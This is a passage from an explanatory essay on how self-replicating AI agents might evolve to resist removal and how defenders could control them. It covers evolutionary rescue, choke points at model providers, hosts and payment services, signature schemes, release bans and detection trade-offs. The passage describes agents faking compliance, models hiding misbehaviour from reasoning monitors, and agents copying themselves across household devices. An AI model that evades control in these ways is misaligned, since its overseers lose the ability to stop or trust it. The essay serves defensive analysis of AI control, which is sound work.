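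Boudry, who disagrees with Müller and colleagues about much else, accepts this logic. In Quillette, he writes that the replicators best at evading destruction are the ones that reproduce, and notes that smallpox is the only infectious disease people have eradicated. But smallpox shows that resistance isn't inevitable. People vaccinated against it for nearly two centuries, and no strain that could evade the vaccine ever became dominant.

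### When the parallel holds

Removal has to leave survivors. If a provider cuts off every member of a lineage at once, selection has nothing left to act on.

Survival also has to depend on heritable differences. If a company deletes half of all runaway agents at random, the survivors are no harder to remove next time. A comeback after a takedown may also have nothing to do with selection. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, police in eight countries acted together against the malware Emotet in 2021, and it was spreading again within a year. Criminals had rebuilt it, which they could do even if none of the old copies were resistant to removal.

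Finally, the survivors must still leave more than one viable copy each on average. Suppose agents leave an average of 1.2 viable copies, and a company starts deleting half of them before they can reproduce. The average falls to 0.6. A variant that the company deletes only 10% of the time leaves 1.08, so its lineage can grow. But suppose the trait that helps the variant avoid deletion also lowers its income, so that it would leave only 1.1 copies if none were deleted. With 10% deleted, it leaves 0.99. The variant then makes up a growing share of the population, but the population still dies out.

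Control can therefore be imperfect, as long as even the hardest-to-remove variant produces fewer than one viable copy per agent on average. Imperfect control also doesn't always select for escape more strongly than for other traits. If a company deletes 10% of ordinary agents and 5% of a variant, the variant's survival rate is only about 6% higher, and differences in income could easily matter more. If it deletes 90% of ordinary agents and 50% of the variant, the variant's survival rate is five times as high.

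### What control rewards

An agent can be hard to remove for harmless reasons. If a marketplace removes agents after complaints, those that do good work will last longer. But so will those that only appear to do good work, and in Lo and Zhao's model, heavier penalties can make that problem worse. In the model, genuine compliance does best only if penalties are strong enough to discourage selfish behaviour but not so strong that agents do better by faking compliance or evading control.

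A made-up example shows how this can happen. An agent uses 5 units a month to follow a rule and 8 to pretend to follow it, because pretending requires convincing evidence. Inspectors make mistakes, so each month they penalise 50% of the agents that ignore the rule, 20% of those that follow it and 10% of those that pretend to.

| Penalty | Average cost of ignoring the rule | Of following it | Of pretending |
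|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 25 units | 12.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 40 units | 20 | 13 | 12 |

An agent loses least by following the rule only if the penalty is between about 17 and 30 units. Better inspection would help more than a heavier penalty. If inspectors wrongly penalised only 10% of the agents that followed the rule, an agent would never lose less by pretending to follow it than by actually following it.

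Lo and Zhao cite a related result from training. When developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, models under strong pressure hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Lo and Zhao also find that good behaviour produced by control can erode once the restrictions end, unless people continue to reward it in some other way.

### Evolutionary rescue

Control can shrink a lineage and still fail if a harder-to-remove variant appears before the last agent stops. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. It is more likely when the lineage makes more copies during its decline, since the variant could arise in any of them.

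Suppose the variant arises once in 100,000 copies and has a 30% chance of becoming established. That is roughly the chance for a single agent that leaves 1.2 viable copies on average. Each new copy then has a 3 in a million chance of rescuing the lineage, and for n copies:

chance of rescue = 1 − e^(−0.000003 × n)

If the lineage makes 50,000 copies before it collapses, the chance is about 14%. If it makes 5 million, rescue is nearly certain.

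The number of copies depends on how large the lineage is when removal begins and how effective the removal is. If each agent leaves an average of r viable copies, where r is below 1, a lineage of N agents makes on average N × r ÷ (1 − r) more copies before it ends. At r = 0.5, it makes an average of N more copies.

| Viable copies per ordinary agent after removal begins | Chance of rescue, starting with 50,000 agents | Starting with 5 million agents |
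|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 74% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 14% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 81% |

In this example, acting early matters more than acting severely, since even very severe control of 5 million agents is more likely to fail than weak control of 50,000. The table also understates the risk of acting late, because it counts only the copies that agents make after removal begins. A lineage of 5 million agents has already made millions of copies by then, so some of them probably already carry the variant.

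The faster the lineage grows, the less time defenders have. If each agent leaves 1.2 viable copies on average every 30 days, a lineage takes about two years to grow from 50,000 members to 5 million. If it doubles every three days, it takes about three weeks. eggsyntax urges companies to plan before such agents appear, because they may be possible to stop before they have spread far but much harder, or even impossible, to stop once they are evolving.

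Using several controls at once can also make rescue much less likely. Doctors treat tuberculosis with a combination of drugs partly for this reason. If an agent needs a separate 1-in-100,000 change to survive each of two controls, only one copy in 10 billion acquires both together. Among 5 million copies, the chance of rescue is far below 1%. The benefit shrinks if defenders introduce the controls one at a time, because the lineage can adapt to each in turn. It also shrinks if one change defeats both controls, or if agents can acquire the changes from each other.

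### Where defenders can act

Agents depend on other people's services, and each service gives defenders a place to act. Most of the options below come from eggsyntax's essay.

| Service | What defenders can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Detect and refuse calls from runaway agents | They can't cut off a model that runs elsewhere |
| Hosting companies | Check servers that call language models very often, and shut down harmful ones | Many ordinary applications make similar calls |
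| Payment services | Require stricter identity checks and freeze accounts | Cards are easier to block than cryptocurrency |
| Communication platforms | Suspend accounts, as X could have done to Spore.fun's agents | An agent may have other sources of income |

eggsyntax adds that internet providers and content delivery networks, which help websites deliver their pages, might also be able to intervene. Security flaws in the software that runs agents might give defenders another way to stop them, though developers are quick to patch such flaws.

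Defenders may not need to find every agent. The bookkeeping agent in the earlier example leaves an average of 1.2 viable copies when 80% of its copies work. If a one-off identity check raised the cost of setting up a copy from $10 to $12.50, that average would fall to 0.96, and the lineage would eventually die out. A legitimate business would hardly notice the extra $2.50. Selection would then favour agents with higher incomes or lower costs, but hiding would help an agent only if it avoided the check.

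Downloadable models weaken model providers' control. A developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so it must build in any safeguards before release. An agent that uses such a model usually still needs a rented server, so hosting companies could stop it. But there are many more hosting companies than leading AI developers, and they would have to coordinate.

An agent that ran its model on household devices wouldn't need a hosting company either. Zhou and Freeman (2026) warn in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices. Such a lineage would have no central point to shut off, although it might take days to double. Device makers and internet providers would become the main defenders, and they could start by fixing insecure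 devices.

The experiments behind this warning, which the two researchers ran at the AI company Anthropic, did not produce such a lineage. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that the simulated devices were unprotected and that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server. Switching off that server would therefore have stopped the process. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication at all. Speed is another obstacle. When the researchers split a model across 15 television boxes, it produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. An agent that slow would struggle to find paying customers, though it would have few bills if it used other people's devices.

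### What the proposed controls would cost

Müller and colleagues propose central control of reproduction, according to The Brighter Side of News. Their proposals include human approval before a system deploys or hosts itself, checks on the origins of adapters and merged models, licences, audits and routine tests for deception.

Rana and Singh suggest more specific rules that would bar agents from obtaining cloud computing by themselves or deploying themselves without supervision. Each variant would also carry a revocable digital signature. If providers accepted only signed agents, revoking one signature could stop every copy of a harmful variant.

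*Robot Evolution* (2021) proposes central control of robots by allowing them to reproduce only at a special centre. The centre could count new robots, limit how many it made each day, test them before release and halt reproduction. This suits robots because somebody has to manufacture their parts. An agent's 50 kilobytes of text can be copied anywhere, so the closest equivalent to the centre is whoever grants the accounts that a copy needs to run.

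Signatures would burden ordinary agents because their files change often. If a thousand agents each saved one note a day and a person spent two minutes approving each note, the reviews would take 33 hours a day. Leaving memory files out of the signature would avoid most of this work, but those files are a major source of mutations. Approving new servers would be easier. For example, an online shop could authorise its agents in advance to rent up to 20 extra servers during a sale, with little loss of flexibility. Müller and colleagues themselves describe a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. Complete control would have far greater drawbacks because of its effect on open models.

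**A ban on release.** Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. It would hardly restrict legitimate agents if it still allowed companies to run copies that they can count and stop. But "release" is hard to define. In the invoice example, the owner never releases anything, but he might lose interest, stop paying and leave behind agents that can pay their own bills. A ban would cover this case only if it also required owners to shut down agents they no longer supervise. For most owners, that would mean keeping a list of their agents' accounts and a reliable way to close them.

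Boudry doubts that people can predict which feral AI systems will cause trouble or block every route they might arise from. He expects people will also need domesticated AI systems to hunt down feral ones, which would require some way to recognise them.

eggsyntax's proposals deal more directly with detection. They include monitoring by model providers, hosts and payment services, and tests of whether agents can set themselves up on a new host, stay active there for about a week and make further copies of themselves. Researchers would also measure how often agents with different personas try to do this. The tests would take developers time and computing power but would restrict legitimate agents very little.

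Monitoring could do more harm, because runaway agents are likely to be rare and eggsyntax expects them to be hard to tell apart from legitimate ones. Suppose there are a million legitimate agents and 100 runaway ones, and a detector flags 1% of the legitimate agents and 90% of the runaway ones. It would flag 10,000 legitimate agents and 90 runaway ones, so automatically shutting down every flagged agent would stop about 111 legitimate agents for every runaway one.

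Another check will probably catch most of the 10 runaway agents that the detector missed if it missed them by chance. But if it missed them because of something in their files, their copies will probably escape it too, so defenders need checks that look for different signs.

Hosts could avoid most of the mistaken shutdowns by contacting the registered owner first. If 95% of the owners of flagged legitimate agents replied in time and nobody replied for the runaway ones, 500 legitimate agents and 90 runaway ones would be left to review. A person could reasonably review those 590 cases before any shutdown, whereas reviewing all 10,090 flagged agents would take 17 times as long.
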